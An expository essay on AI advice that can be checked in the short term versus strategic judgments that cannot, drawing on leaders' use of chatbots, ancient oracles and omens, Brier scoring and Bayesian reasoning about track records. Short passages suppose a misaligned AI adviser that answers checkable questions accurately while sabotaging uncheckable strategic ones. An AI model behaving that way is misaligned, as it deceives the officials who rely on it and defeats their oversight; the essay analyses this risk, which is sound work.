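# Checkable short-term AI advice and uncheckable long-term strategic judgment

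## What can and cannot be checked in an adviser's counsel

People can test some of the advice they receive against events but have to take the rest on trust. A forecast of next month's inflation can be checked against the official figure within weeks, while a recommendation to build a fleet of nuclear reactors cannot be checked for decades, if ever. Advice from an oracle, a human expert or an AI system is partially falsifiable when events can prove some of its claims wrong but others, often the most important, cannot be tested. The problem is old, but it has become a practical one for governments because ministers and heads of state now put questions of every kind to AI models. Whether being able to check some of the advice protects them or only leads them to trust the rest is an open question.

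### A president and a chatbot

House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to President Donald Trump about press reports that he had spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, at an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. According to the reports, Trump asked how Venezuelans would respond if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. A few weeks later, US forces seized Maduro. Venezuelan exiles in the United States celebrated, and Trump reportedly concluded that Grok was "ingenious".

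The letter's writers are Trump's political opponents and were relaying what unnamed officials had told TIME. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

Grok's forecast of a crowd's reaction could be checked within days. Maduro's capture did not settle whether the United States should have seized him, and even a good forecast of the celebrations does not show how Venezuela will be governed in ten years. When reporters later asked Trump about elections there, he said the country was "not really ready for them yet", according to PBS's *Trump says Venezuela is not ready yet for elections*.

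Other leaders describe more modest habits. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, says he uses AI tools "quite often" for a second opinion, asking what others have done and whether to think the complete opposite (Danh, *AI in government?*, 2025). Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, also uses AI regularly (Stokel-Walker, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, 2026). In Britain, the former technology secretary Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT for policy advice, while his successor and the current AI minister use no chatbot for ministerial business (Tech.eu, *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business*, 2026). Ministers who don't use AI may still receive advice prepared with it, since the same government expects its officials to use it. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Dunn argues in *The silent coup* (2026) that AI models are now part of the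 advice and intelligence behind British government decisions generally.

### Checkable questions and strategic judgments

A question is checkable if its answer arrives soon enough and clearly enough to score the adviser and change course.

A question can be checkable even when the stakes are high. According to the House Democrats' letter, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East, acting on an intelligence report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The question was checkable because a ship's cargo is a plain fact and officials learned of the error soon enough to act on it.

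Grok's forecast is vague. "Many" has no number attached, and "probably" leaves room for the opposite, so almost any crowd could be taken as confirmation. The celebrations the letter mentions took place among exiles in the United States, who are a poor sample of the people who stayed in Venezuela. A more precise question would have been whether at least 60% of adults in Venezuela would tell a pollster, within a month, that they approved of the capture.

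Much routine government work is easy to check. British officials used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. According to the government, as reported by Stokel-Walker, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking it. An expert can read a sample of responses and see whether each one was put under the right theme. Experts could not use the same method to check advice on whether the government should reorganise the water industry, however long they spent.

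That last question calls for a strategic judgment, which is a recommendation about a consequential course of action whose results come late, cannot be undone, or cannot be compared with what the alternative would have brought. The time horizon of a forecast or recommendation is the time between making it and the outcome that would score it. Strategic judgments tend to have long time horizons, which is one reason they are hard to check.

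### Four ways a judgment escapes

*The outcome comes late.* A government that adopts a twenty-year energy plan in 2026 is relying on forecasts of electricity demand, fuel prices and construction costs in 2046. By then the minister will have left office, and the company that built the AI adviser will have replaced it many times. Even if the results show how good the advice was, they will come too late to help anyone choose a better adviser in 2026.

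An adviser's recommendations are much harder to check than its forecasts, because checking a recommendation requires knowing what would have happened under an alternative that was never tried. A government that goes to war can see the war's results, but not whether staying out would have brought peace or a worse war. If Venezuela one day holds free elections, supporters of Maduro's capture will credit it, and critics will answer that he would have fallen anyway. An inflation forecast can be scored against the published figure alone. But when a central bank raises interest rates on an adviser's recommendation and inflation falls, that figure doesn't show whether inflation would have fallen without the rise.

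*The choice cannot be undone.* Learning quickly and clearly that advice was wrong may still be of no use. Suppose a country starts a war because an adviser predicts that the enemy will surrender within a week. On the eighth day everyone knows that the adviser was wrong, but the country cannot end the war by itself. Choices of this kind also rarely repeat, so there may never be a second case in which to apply the lesson.

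*The verdict depends on values.* Fifty years after a country adopts a constitution, historians may agree that it made governments stable and reform slow, but still disagree about whether the stability was worth the slower reform.

A dispute in South Korea in October 2026 involved both a factual question and a value judgment. President Lee Jae Myung had brought the heads of two investigative agencies into Cabinet meetings, and critics said their attendance would damage the agencies' independence. Lee posted answers from Google's AI model Gemini stating that the law places both agencies under the president's authority. Opposition politicians then questioned Gemini themselves. One reported a warning that attendance could make the agencies look compromised, and another reported an answer that regular attendance was inappropriate. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*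 (2026) describes the exchange and quotes Lee's office, which insisted that he had used the tool to check facts about laws, not to ask how to govern. Gemini's answers are compatible, since an arrangement can be lawful and unwise. Anyone can check the legal claim by opening the Government Organization Act. No document can settle whether attendance is appropriate, because that depends on how much weight a person gives to presidential supervision against the appearance of independence.

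Most real decisions meet several of these obstacles at once, in different strengths:

| | Outcome comes late | Alternative never tried | Choice cannot be undone | Verdict depends on values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly inflation forecast | No, a few weeks | Does not matter for scoring | No, a new forecast follows next month | Hardly, once people accept the index |
| Twenty-year energy plan | Yes | Yes, though other countries offer rough comparisons | Partly: a government can cancel plants but not recover the money | Partly: cost against emissions and security of supply |
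| War | Battles quickly, the settlement slowly | Yes | Yes | Largely: how many deaths an aim is worth |
| Constitution | Yes, over generations | Yes | Partly: amendments are possible, but institutions grow up around the text | Yes |

### Hard to check now, or never checkable

Much of the advice that can't be checked when it is given can be checked later. A strategy paper that nobody can grade on the day it arrives may be fairly easy to grade six months later, when some of its predictions have come true or failed. Lateness is the only one of the four obstacles that waiting removes, provided someone wrote down the predictions at the start.

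The energy plan can be only partly checked in advance. Its overall wisdom will stay uncertain for twenty years, but it rests on narrower claims that can be checked much earlier, such as the cost of the first reactor after three years or the growth of demand after five. If those claims prove wrong, the minister finds out while there is still money left to redirect. Even if they hold, the plan may still be a mistake for reasons that appear in year fifteen.

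However long people wait, they cannot observe what would have happened under an option nobody tried. A government can run a trial for small repeated choices, such as giving a new electricity tariff to some towns and not to others, but not for a single national decision. Analysts can still estimate the result of the untried option, for instance by comparing a country with neighbours that chose differently. These estimates are useful, but they rest on assumptions that a determined defender of the original advice can always dispute. Disagreements about values are even harder to settle, because a person who prizes stability and a person who prizes reform can read the same complete history and judge the same constitution differently. When a choice is irreversible, people may learn that it was wrong but be unable to undo it, so the knowledge helps only their successors.

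AI researchers face a version of the same problem when they train models. They call a task hard to supervise when it has no clear criteria for success and human judgment of the result is systematically flawed. Strategic advice fits that description well. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work they cannot evaluate unaided.

### Keeping score

For checkable questions, an adviser's track record is its scored results. The simplest score counts right and wrong answers, but it ignores how sure the adviser was. A better method is to have the adviser give a probability for each answer and score those probabilities.

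An adviser's probability forecasts can be checked for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events to which a calibrated adviser gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Forecasts can also be checked with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

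Suppose an adviser gives each of ten events a 70% chance, and seven of them happen. The adviser is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The gap is 0.3 for each of the seven events that happened and 0.7 for each of the three that didn't, which gives a score of (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. An adviser that gave each event a 90% chance would score (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. A person who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would also score 0.25, so the second adviser's overconfidence cancels the benefit of correctly judging that the events were more likely than not.

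Suppose another adviser gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the three that did not. Every gap is 0.1, so the score is 0.01. This adviser is a little too cautious, so it is less well calibrated than the adviser who always said 70%, but it is far more useful because it could distinguish the events that would happen from those that would not.

Checking an adviser's calibration requires many cases. If an adviser gives a twenty-year plan a 70% chance of success, both success and failure are compatible with that estimate. A strategic judgment usually has only one outcome to check, which reveals almost nothing about calibration.

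### The minister's question

In a hypothetical case, an energy minister has asked an AI adviser forty monthly questions, such as whether the average wholesale price of electricity would rise the next month and whether gas storage would be above 80% at the end of that month. The adviser got 36 right. The minister now asks it whether the country should commit for twenty years to a programme of new nuclear reactors.

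At one question a month, the track record took three years and four months to build. Forty twenty-year commitments, made one after another, would take 800 years. The minister will therefore never have a comparable record for the question that matters most, and must decide how much the 36 correct answers should count as evidence that the adviser is right about it. That decision is partly a matter of probability theory and partly one of psychology, because people may raise or lower their trust in an adviser on one kind of task after seeing its results on another, an effect called carry-over of trust.

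On one view, being able to check some of the advice protects the minister. The forty questions gave a poor adviser many chances to fail in public before anything irreversible depended on it. The skills behind a good monthly forecast, such as reading data properly and admitting doubt, may well help with twenty-year judgments too. The company that sells the adviser has a reason to keep it accurate. The four misses are also useful as a regular reminder that the adviser makes mistakes.

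The rival view is that the record builds confidence that spreads to questions where nothing can correct it. The minister learned to rely on the adviser for gas storage and electricity prices, and came to trust it on other questions too. If the adviser had no record, the minister would have been more suspicious and perhaps sought a second opinion. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, made a similar point about Kristersson's use of chatbots. Euronews' *لم نصوت لتشات جي بي تي* (2025) quotes her, in Arabic, as saying that the more people rely on AI for simple things, the greater the risk of overconfidence. A misaligned adviser, one whose aims differ from those of the person it advises, would also have good reason to be accurate on exactly the questions that the minister can score.

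If the first view is right, ministers with well-scored advisers should make better long-term decisions than ministers with unscored advisers. If the second is right, they should make worse ones, because they rely on the advice more than its quality warrants. A direct test would require grading the long-term decisions, which nobody can do in time. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, and much of it concerns the narrower questions of how closely short-term skill is correlated with long-term skill and how closely people's trust follows skill.

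## What rulers could test in oracles and omens

Ancient kings faced much the same problem as the energy minister, with oracles and omens in place of an AI adviser. Records from Assyria and China show that kings asked precise questions and kept consulting the omens anyway. The familiar explanation that the answers were too vague ever to be wrong is therefore incomplete. If vagueness were all that hid an oracle's failures, precise questions would soon have exposed them.

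### Croesus and the tortoise

The best-known story of a ruler testing his advisers comes from Herodotus, a Greek historian of the fifth century BC. Croesus, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, was wondering whether to attack Persia before it grew too strong. He first wanted to find out which oracles were worth asking.

Croesus sent messengers to several oracles with orders to count the days after leaving Sardis, his capital. On the hundredth day they were to ask what Croesus was doing, write down the answer and bring it home. That day he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze pot with a bronze lid, which he thought nobody could guess. In the translation in the Open University's *Croesus tests the oracles*, the Pythia, the priestess who spoke for the god at Delphi, answers in verse that she can smell a tortoise boiling with lamb, with bronze beneath and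 above.

Croesus accepted Delphi as a true oracle as soon as he read this. He decided that the oracle of Amphiaraus had passed too, although Herodotus admits, in the text on the Perseus website, that he cannot say what its answer was. To win the favour of the god at Delphi, Croesus then sacrificed three thousand animals and melted down enough treasure to make 117 ingots of gold and gold alloy.

Croesus's messengers now asked both oracles whether he should send an army against the Persians and whether he should look for allies. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (trans. A. D. Godley, 1920), both replied that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked, and that he should find the mightiest of the Greeks and make them his friends. Croesus was overjoyed and sent two gold coins to every man in Delphi. He also asked how long his reign would last, and Delphi told him not to worry until a mule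 became king of the Medes, whom the Persians ruled. He made an alliance with Sparta, went to war and lost his own empire.

Croesus knew the right answer to his test, so he could score the replies as soon as they arrived, and the answer was so odd that a lucky guess was very unlikely. But the Open University points out that he had asked what was happening, not what would happen. A correct reply showed at most that Delphi could discover hidden facts about the present. An informant who had heard about the king's plan could have supplied the same reply without knowing how a war with Persia would go. An oracle with its own political aims would also have had good reason to pass the test.

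Croesus asked the oracles whether he should attack Persia, which called for a strategic judgment. They told him what would happen if he attacked, which was not quite a recommendation, and he concluded for himself that he should.

### Was the reply ambiguous?

The reply is usually read as a trick. It did not name the empire that would fall, and according to the Open University, Croesus should have asked which one. He heard what he hoped to hear, and as an all-powerful king he had nobody to dispute his interpretation.

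Arieti, in *Inquiries to Delphi and to Amphiaraus*, defends Croesus. The forecast about a great empire may look ambiguous by itself, but it came with advice to find strong allies, which a king would not need in order to lose. Together, the two parts of the reply could hardly suggest anything but victory, and Arieti asks what more Croesus could reasonably have done. He still thinks the oracle was deliberately ambiguous.

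The advice about allies doesn't settle the matter, since a king who is likely to lose has even more need of friends. But Arieti is right that the second meaning is much easier to see after the defeat than before it. On his reading, Delphi let Croesus expect something definite, that Persia would fall, and when this proved false, the ambiguity saved the oracle's reputation. In Herodotus, Delphi answers the defeated king's complaint by saying that he should have asked which empire the god meant, and that the "mule" was the Persian king Cyrus, who had a Median mother and a Persian father. Nobody could have checked the prophecy about the mule in advance, because nobody knew what would count as a mule.

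Doubts about the story go back to antiquity, when Cicero thought the whole tale of the oracles was an invention. In *Testing the Oracles*, Arieti quotes an older commentary by How and Wells, who suspected that Delphi had made up the story of the test or, alternatively, that Croesus had staged the test to impress his Greek allies. Arieti finds the king's behaviour psychologically believable but notes that Herodotus himself records several cases of corruption at Delphi. The story is therefore poor evidence of what the Pythia said, but better evidence that Greeks of the fifth century BC understood the idea of checking an adviser on a question with a known answer and could see how such a check might go wrong.

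### Clear answers at Delphi

The classicist Joseph Fontenrose argued in *The Delphic Oracle* (1978) that the riddling Pythia is largely a literary creation. He catalogued the surviving responses as historical, quasi-historical, legendary or fictional. According to the University of California Press's summary, he concluded that the Pythia gave clear and coherent answers directly to the people who consulted her.

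The classification matters because the famous riddles come from stories written down long afterwards. In a letter answering a critical review by Peter Green, Fontenrose explained that he called a response historical only if the Pythia gave it within the lifetime of the earliest writer who reports it. The replies to Croesus don't qualify, since Croesus fell in about 546 BC and Herodotus was born some sixty years later. Fontenrose added that "historical" in his sense does not mean authentic, since an early report can also be wrong.

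His catalogue weakens the claim that Delphi survived by being vague, but it doesn't show that anyone could have caught Delphi in an error, because a clear answer may still be impossible to check. If the Pythia told a city to sacrifice to a particular god, the citizens knew exactly what to do, but no later event could prove the instruction wrong. Omens that forecast events are a better test.

### Forty days at Karibtu

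The kings of Assyria asked for many forecasts of events. In the seventh century BC, diviners working for King Esarhaddon and his son Ashurbanipal put plain written questions to the sun god Shamash, then killed a ram and looked for the answer in its liver and other organs. State Archives of Assyria online's *Queries to the Sungod* (2020) contains 353 of these texts. The same project's *Queries Relating to Asia Minor and Cappadocia* lists questions such as whether the Scythians would invade Assyria through the passes of Hubushkia and whether Assyrian troops would conquer a particular fortress.

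Starr (1990), in *Queries to the Sungod*, explains that the diviners' questions often specified a period during which the event might occur and to which the answer applied. The surviving periods run from 7 to 100 days. Starr finds them even in questions about the loyalty of officials.

*Who Will Appear Before the City?* reproduces one query, in Starr's translation, about a border city called Karibtu. The query would need very little added to serve as a question in a modern forecasting tournament. The diviners asked whether an enemy leader named Kashtaritu, the Medes, or any other enemy would capture the city within forty days. They listed ways it might fall, including battering rams, famine and peaceful negotiation. They also asked the god to disregard anything that happened after the forty days, any plundering in the countryside, and any enemy who thought about attacking but turned back.

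The diviners also asked the god to disregard faults in the ritual, such as an unclean person near the ram or a priest in dirty clothes. Starr takes these clauses as an attempt to keep accidents from spoiling the answer. Taken at face value, they should have made failures harder to excuse, because the diviners had already asked the god to overlook the faults they could most easily blame.

So the Assyrians had a precise question, a deadline and a written record, but no score of how often the answers proved right. The tablets generally contain the question and a description of the organs, and those from Esarhaddon's reign rarely explain what the organs meant. The format did not require a note, forty days later, on whether Karibtu was still in Assyrian hands. Diviners sometimes repeated the procedure with a second or third animal, but this could only show whether the readings agreed, not whether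 they were correct.

The kings put strategic questions to the same god in the same form. Esarhaddon asked whether Bartatua, king of the Scythians, would stay loyal to Assyria if he married an Assyrian princess. The surviving text sets no deadline, and Bartatua might have kept the treaty for ten years and broken it in the eleventh. Esarhaddon also could never have learned how Bartatua would have behaved without the marriage.

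### The king who was always right

Diviners at China's Shang court, in the late second millennium BC, recorded what happened after their forecasts. They heated ox shoulder blades and tortoise shells until cracks formed, and the king interpreted the cracks. According to *Decoding history's bones* (Wang and Shi, 2025), a complete inscription gives the date and the diviner, the question, the king's forecast and the outcome.

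That is the basic form of a track record, and the results look superb. Facts and Details' *Reading Oracle Bone Inscriptions* remarks drily that, according to his own recorders, the king was always right. In at least one exception, someone asked whether all would go well if a man named Shi went to inspect the army. The king foresaw no obstacle on the road, but Shi died 28 days later. Google Arts & Culture, which displays the bone, calls this the only obvious mistaken forecast found so far, out of at least 100,000 inscribed pieces from the period.

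Most of those pieces do not record an outcome, so the king's true score is not 99,999 out of 100,000. The lack of misses is still suspicious, because a king who was guessing about journeys, illnesses and battles would often have been wrong. By far the most likely explanation is that his recorders usually added the outcome when it suited him, which can make a worthless method look perfect even if every recorded outcome is accurate. Modern tests also show that a diviner could control the direction of a crack and so choose the answer.

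The same bones record questions that no outcome could settle. When the king had a toothache, his diviners tried to establish which dead ancestor was causing it, proposing first his father's spirit and then his grandfather's. If the tooth stopped hurting after a sacrifice, that would not have shown which ancestor had been angry, or that any had been.

### How people absorb a failure

People do see precise claims fail, and they need some way to cope with the failure. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard gave the classic description of this in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), a study of a people in central Africa. To find out, for instance, whether a man had bewitched a relative, Azande gave poison to a chicken and asked the poison to kill the bird if the answer was yes. They then checked the verdict with a second chicken, asking the poison to spare the bird if the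 answer was yes.

The two results could contradict each other, so the method could fail within minutes. When that happened, Azande might blame a bad batch of poison, a broken taboo or witchcraft interfering with the oracle. Each explanation was reasonable to someone who already accepted the oracle. A physicist whose instrument gives two different readings also suspects the instrument before abandoning physics, but physicists have other evidence that their instruments usually work.

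*The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (Hong and Henrich, 2021) describes the same tolerance of error in divination among the Yi and Wa peoples of south-west China. Villagers compared diviners to doctors, who also make mistakes, and 96% of the 76 people interviewed thought that some diviners were better than others. When the researchers asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works, the average answer was 64% of the time, and only 9% said never. People who expect some failures have no reason to give up on divination after one bad result, so they look for a better diviner instead.

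If people heard about every failure, their estimates should still fall towards the truth. Hong and Henrich argue that people don't hear about them all. Diviners advertise their successes, and believers tend to forget results that don't fit. In a community that relies on divination, talking about a failure may also look like disloyalty.

Unreported failures can make a diviner seem much more accurate than he is. Suppose he guesses the sex of 100 clients' unborn children and is right half the time, by chance. If all 50 clients with correct guesses talk about them but 60% of the other 50 keep quiet, the neighbours hear of 50 successes and 20 failures, and he seems to be right 71% of the time. The neighbours may also fail to compare his record with chance, which Hong, in his doctoral dissertation, treats as a separate reason why useless methods last.

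Hong and Henrich built a computer simulation to see how such beliefs pass between generations. Each simulated person starts with an expectation of how often a method works, then revises it based on personal experience, other people's reports and seeing others use the method. The method works 10% of the time. When people reported all their failures, the average belief ended up much closer to 10% than when they left out 30% or 60% of them. The simulated people revised their beliefs sensibly, so the larger errors came from the missing reports.

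Watching what other people do can also mislead. A sick man may sacrifice a chicken on the advice of a diviner he doubts, because losing a chicken matters little compared with his health. Neighbours who don't know about his doubt see the sacrifice and conclude that he believes. In the simulation, this mistake raised confidence when the possible benefit was large compared with what people gave up to seek it. A ruler facing a war or an epidemic would be most likely to consult an oracle under the same condition.

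### An eclipse in Beijing

Croesus, the Assyrians and the Shang kings all relied on methods with no real predictive power. By contrast, Johann Adam Schall von Bell, a German Jesuit in seventeenth-century Beijing, could predict eclipses very well. Chinese emperors needed astronomers to forecast eclipses and produce the official calendar. Eclipse forecasts are especially easy to check because everyone can see whether the eclipse comes on time.

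In 1644 the Manchus took Beijing and founded the Qing dynasty, and Schall offered them his services. He predicted the solar eclipse of 1 September to the minute, while Chinese astronomers were off by half an hour and Muslim astronomers by an hour, according to the Independent Chinese PEN Center's *A Jesuit Astronomer in a Qing Emperor's Court*. By the end of the year he was head of the Bureau of Astronomy. The error margins come from this popular account, but the appointment is well established, and *Revisiting the Calendar Case (1664-1669)* (Jami, 2015) also dates it to 1644.

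Besides astronomy, the job covered the calendar's notes on lucky and unlucky days, which advised people what to do on each. Liu (2020), in *When Missionary Astronomy Encountered Chinese Astrology*, describes how Schall reformed the astronomical calculations and then proposed to rewrite these notes using Western astrology. His skill with eclipses had helped give him authority over both the calculations and the notes, though it was no evidence that he knew which days were lucky.

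The eclipse was probably not the only reason for Schall's appointment, since a new dynasty needed a calendar quickly and had few people to choose from. Liu also doesn't portray Schall as cynically exploiting his success. She traces his interest in astrology to the attitudes of the Catholic Church and to his Aristotelian training. The case does show that an adviser can be honest, and skilled at the questions people can check, and still end up with authority over questions where his skill is no help.

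Wrong eclipse forecasts could also reduce the Jesuits' influence. Under the previous dynasty, a mistake about the eclipse of 1634 had damaged the case for adopting Western methods. Nobody could have shown that Schall had chosen the wrong lucky day.

### From diviners to AI advisers

For the minister in the first section, the practical lesson is that somebody has to list the questions in advance and then count every miss. Asking precise questions, as the Assyrians did, is not enough. Recording outcomes is not enough either if the recorders choose which ones to write down, as seems likely at the Shang court. A president who remembers that a chatbot was right about Venezuela has one striking success, and diviners have always been able to offer that kind of evidence.

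The excuses have modern counterparts too. When an AI model gets something wrong, its user can blame a badly worded question or say that the next version will do better. These explanations are harder to dismiss than a broken taboo because they are often correct, but a minister who accepts them every time will never lower his opinion of the model.

Divination and AI models differ in skill. No method of divination has ever been shown to beat chance on the questions it could be tested on, so an honest count of correct answers would have given Croesus or Esarhaddon reason to stop asking. AI models have measurable skill at forecasting, at least over short periods, so the same count may lead the minister to rely on them more, which would be right for short-term questions. Careful scoring can expose a fraud, but an adviser with real skill will pass, as Schall did.

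## What a good record shows about untested questions

Schall advised the Chinese court on eclipses and lucky days, which are unrelated subjects. The energy minister's case in the first section is harder, because next month's gas storage and the next twenty years of nuclear power are both matters of energy policy, and an adviser that understands one may well understand the other. How much its 36 correct answers out of 40 should count in favour of its advice on reactors depends on what connects the two kinds of question.

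### The argument for trusting the record

The view that partial checking protects the minister rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Success on checked questions shows that the adviser is reliable on questions of that kind.
2. The same abilities produce its answers to unchecked questions.
3. It behaves the same way when nobody can check the answer.

If all three are true, the record supports trust in the adviser's strategic judgment.

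The forty answers are evidence for premise 1 only. Premise 2 would be false if the adviser did well on monthly questions by following recent data and seasonal patterns, which are little help in judging whether a reactor programme will survive cost overruns and five elections. Evidence on that premise has to come from forecasts over longer horizons. Premise 3 would be false if the adviser were less careful or less honest on questions nobody would score. Evidence on that has to come from how companies train AI models and from advisers' incentives.

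### Forty answers and three hypotheses

A small calculation shows how much we can infer from the record alone. It assumes that every question has a right yes-or-no answer, including the reactor question, even though nobody can look that answer up.

The minister considers three hypotheses about the adviser's skill. An adviser with no skill is right half the time on everything. An adviser with broad skill is right 90% of the time on both monthly and twenty-year questions. An adviser with local skill is right 90% of the time on monthly questions but only half the time on twenty-year ones. Before seeing any results, the minister gives "no skill" a probability of 1/2 and the other two hypotheses 1/4 each.

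Bayes' theorem revises such probabilities by multiplying each starting probability by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. An adviser that guesses has about a 1 in 12 million chance of getting exactly 36 of 40 questions right, while one that is right 90% of the time has about a 21% chance. The record is therefore about 2.5 million times as likely from the skilled adviser as from the guesser, and the probability of "no skill" falls almost to zero.

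The odds between broad and local skill don't move, because both hypotheses predict the same performance on monthly questions:

P(broad | record) / P(local | record) = (0.21 / 0.21) × (0.25 / 0.25) = 1

Each hypothesis now has a probability of about 1/2. Before seeing the record, the minister could expect the adviser to be right about a twenty-year question 60% of the time (0.5 × 50% + 0.25 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%). After seeing it, the minister can expect 70% (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%).

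That is a real gain, but a longer record of this kind can't add to it. If the adviser went on to get 360 of 400 monthly questions right, the minister could be even more certain that it wasn't guessing, but the figure for reactors would still be 70%.

The ceiling depends on the starting probabilities, and mostly on one feature of them:

| No skill | Broad skill | Local skill | Expected long-term accuracy before the record | After the record |
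|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 60% | 70% |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 50% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 66% | 82% |
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 52% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 70% | 90% |

A minister who began almost certain that the adviser was useless reaches the same conclusion as one who began with an open mind, because forty answers are enough to overcome that doubt. The conclusion depends on how probable broad skill was compared with local skill at the start, which the record does not affect. The minister in the last row reaches 90% only by ruling out local skill in advance, which amounts to assuming premises 2 and 3.

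A good record can even make an adviser's long-term advice less trustworthy. Suppose the minister also considers a misaligned adviser that is right on 90% of monthly questions but only 10% of twenty-year ones, where it serves somebody else's aims. If this hypothesis starts at 1/4, "no skill" at 1/2, and broad and local skill at 1/8 each, the good record lowers expected long-term accuracy from 45% to 40%. The 36 correct answers rule out the harmless "no skill" hypothesis, which makes competent sabotage more likely. Most ministers would give sabotage a much lower starting probability than 1/4, but the record would still raise it.

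Premise 1 is also open to some doubt. The figure of 2.5 million assumes that someone without skill would get half the questions right, but some of the minister's questions were probably easier than that. Gas storage changes slowly, so someone who always predicted no change from one month to the next might do quite well. If this rule is right 80% of the time, an adviser who is right 90% of the time is only about four times as likely as the rule to score 36 out of 40. The minister should have scored the rule on the same forty questions.

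To tell broad skill from local skill, the minister needs questions that the two kinds of adviser would answer with different accuracy. Suppose the adviser answers ten questions about the following year and gets eight right, and that an adviser with local skill would be guessing at that distance. The result is 4.4 times as likely under broad skill as under local skill, which raises expected accuracy on the reactor question to about 83%. But an adviser whose skill extends only one year ahead would have done just as well.

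### White swans and brave lions

Philosophers of science have long argued about a closely related puzzle, the problem of irrelevant conjunction, or "tacking". On a simple account of evidence, an observation supports a theory if the theory implies it. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, point out the unwelcome consequence that evidence supporting a hypothesis also supports that hypothesis joined to any other claim, however irrelevant. In an example from Pitts (2011), *Irrelevant Conjunction and the Ratio Measure or Historical Skepticism*, seeing white swans should not make people more confident that all swans are white and all lions are brave.

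Branden Fitelson has given an exact definition of an irrelevant addition, which *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013) sets out. A claim J is irrelevant to a hypothesis H, with respect to evidence x, when

P(x | H) = P(x | J and H)

so adding J makes the evidence neither more nor less likely. Radio-astronomy measurements may support the general theory of relativity's figure for how far the sun's gravity bends light. The measurements are exactly as likely if one adds that the radioactivity of water from the Fukushima nuclear plant is within acceptable levels.

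Saying that the adviser has broad skill means saying both that it is reliable on monthly questions and that it is reliable on twenty-year questions. If the first claim is true, the chance of 36 correct answers out of 40 is 21%, whether or not the second is also true.

Hawthorne and Fitelson accept that the evidence supports the whole conjunction, but they show that it supports the conjunction less than the relevant part alone. In the minister's case, the probability that the adviser is reliable on monthly questions rises by about 50 percentage points, from 50% to nearly 100%, while the probability of broad skill rises by only 25 points, from 25% to 50%. Measured as a ratio, however, both roughly double. Pitts uses the ratio measure and finds that the conjunction gains as much support as the relevant part, but he adds that the irrelevant claim itself gains none.

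In the minister's case, the probability of the claim about twenty-year questions also rose from 25% to 50%, because the minister's three hypotheses leave out a fourth type of adviser, one who is poor at monthly questions but good at twenty-year ones. Such advisers surely exist. A historian who has spent a career studying reactor programmes may have no idea how much gas will be in storage next month. By leaving this type out, the minister assumed that long-term skill never occurs without short-term skill, so any evidence of short-term skill had to make long-term skill more probable.

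Suppose the minister instead treats the two skills as independent, with a 50% chance that the adviser has the short-term skill and a 25% chance that it has the long-term skill. Expected accuracy on reactors again starts at 60%, and it stays there after the 36 correct answers. The earlier rise to 70% came entirely from the minister's belief that the two skills go together.

### Towers and the moon

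Scientists nevertheless trust many instruments well beyond the range in which anyone has checked them. They are usually right to do so, and astronomy could hardly have begun without that trust.

In 1610 Galileo reported mountains on the moon that nobody could see without a telescope. His opponents could reasonably ask whether the lenses had produced them. The philosopher Robert Cummins, whom Irikefe quotes in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, thought the proper response was to point the telescope at objects of known size, shape, distance and colour and see what distortions it introduced. Anyone who accepts this can say that the minister did the same by asking the adviser forty questions with known answers.

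Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, describes prediction as projecting what people know onto "uncharted territory". The projection is convincing to the extent that they are sure of their observations and sure that their theory has captured the pattern that carries over. The minister can be quite sure of the forty scores but has no theory about what carries over from gas storage to reactors.

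Cummins was writing about the intuitions that philosophers consult when they consider imaginary cases. He thought nobody could check these intuitions the way Galileo checked his telescope, because a proper check would require some other way of knowing the right answers. He concluded that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed". The same could be said of advice on reactors, since a minister who already knew whether the programme was right would not need the adviser.

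Irikefe objects that ordinary eyesight would fail Cummins's test. An eye specialist who checks a patient's vision with a chart relies on their own vision, and someone in the chain of testers must have eyes that nobody has tested. Irikefe prefers a less strict standard from Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues, who hold that checking an instrument against known answers in part of its range, together with a theory of how it works, can justify trusting it in the rest.

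The theory matters because checking the telescope against known answers would not have been enough to vindicate Galileo. The philosopher Edouard Machery, whom Irikefe also quotes, notes that people could test the telescope on towers and other things on earth but not on lunar craters. Galileo's opponent Martin Horky used this gap against him.

*Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy* (Magnus, 2003) examines how Galileo persuaded people to trust the telescope's view of the sky, following an account by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Nobody who had seen the telescope work on distant buildings in Venice worried that it might fail in London. Galileo had to persuade people that the boundary between earth and sky was as irrelevant as the distance between the two cities. One way was to start with details in the sky that sharp-eyed people could see unaided and everyone could see through the telescope,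 and work outwards from there. He also challenged the boundary itself by cataloguing changes in the heavens, which his contemporaries believed never changed.

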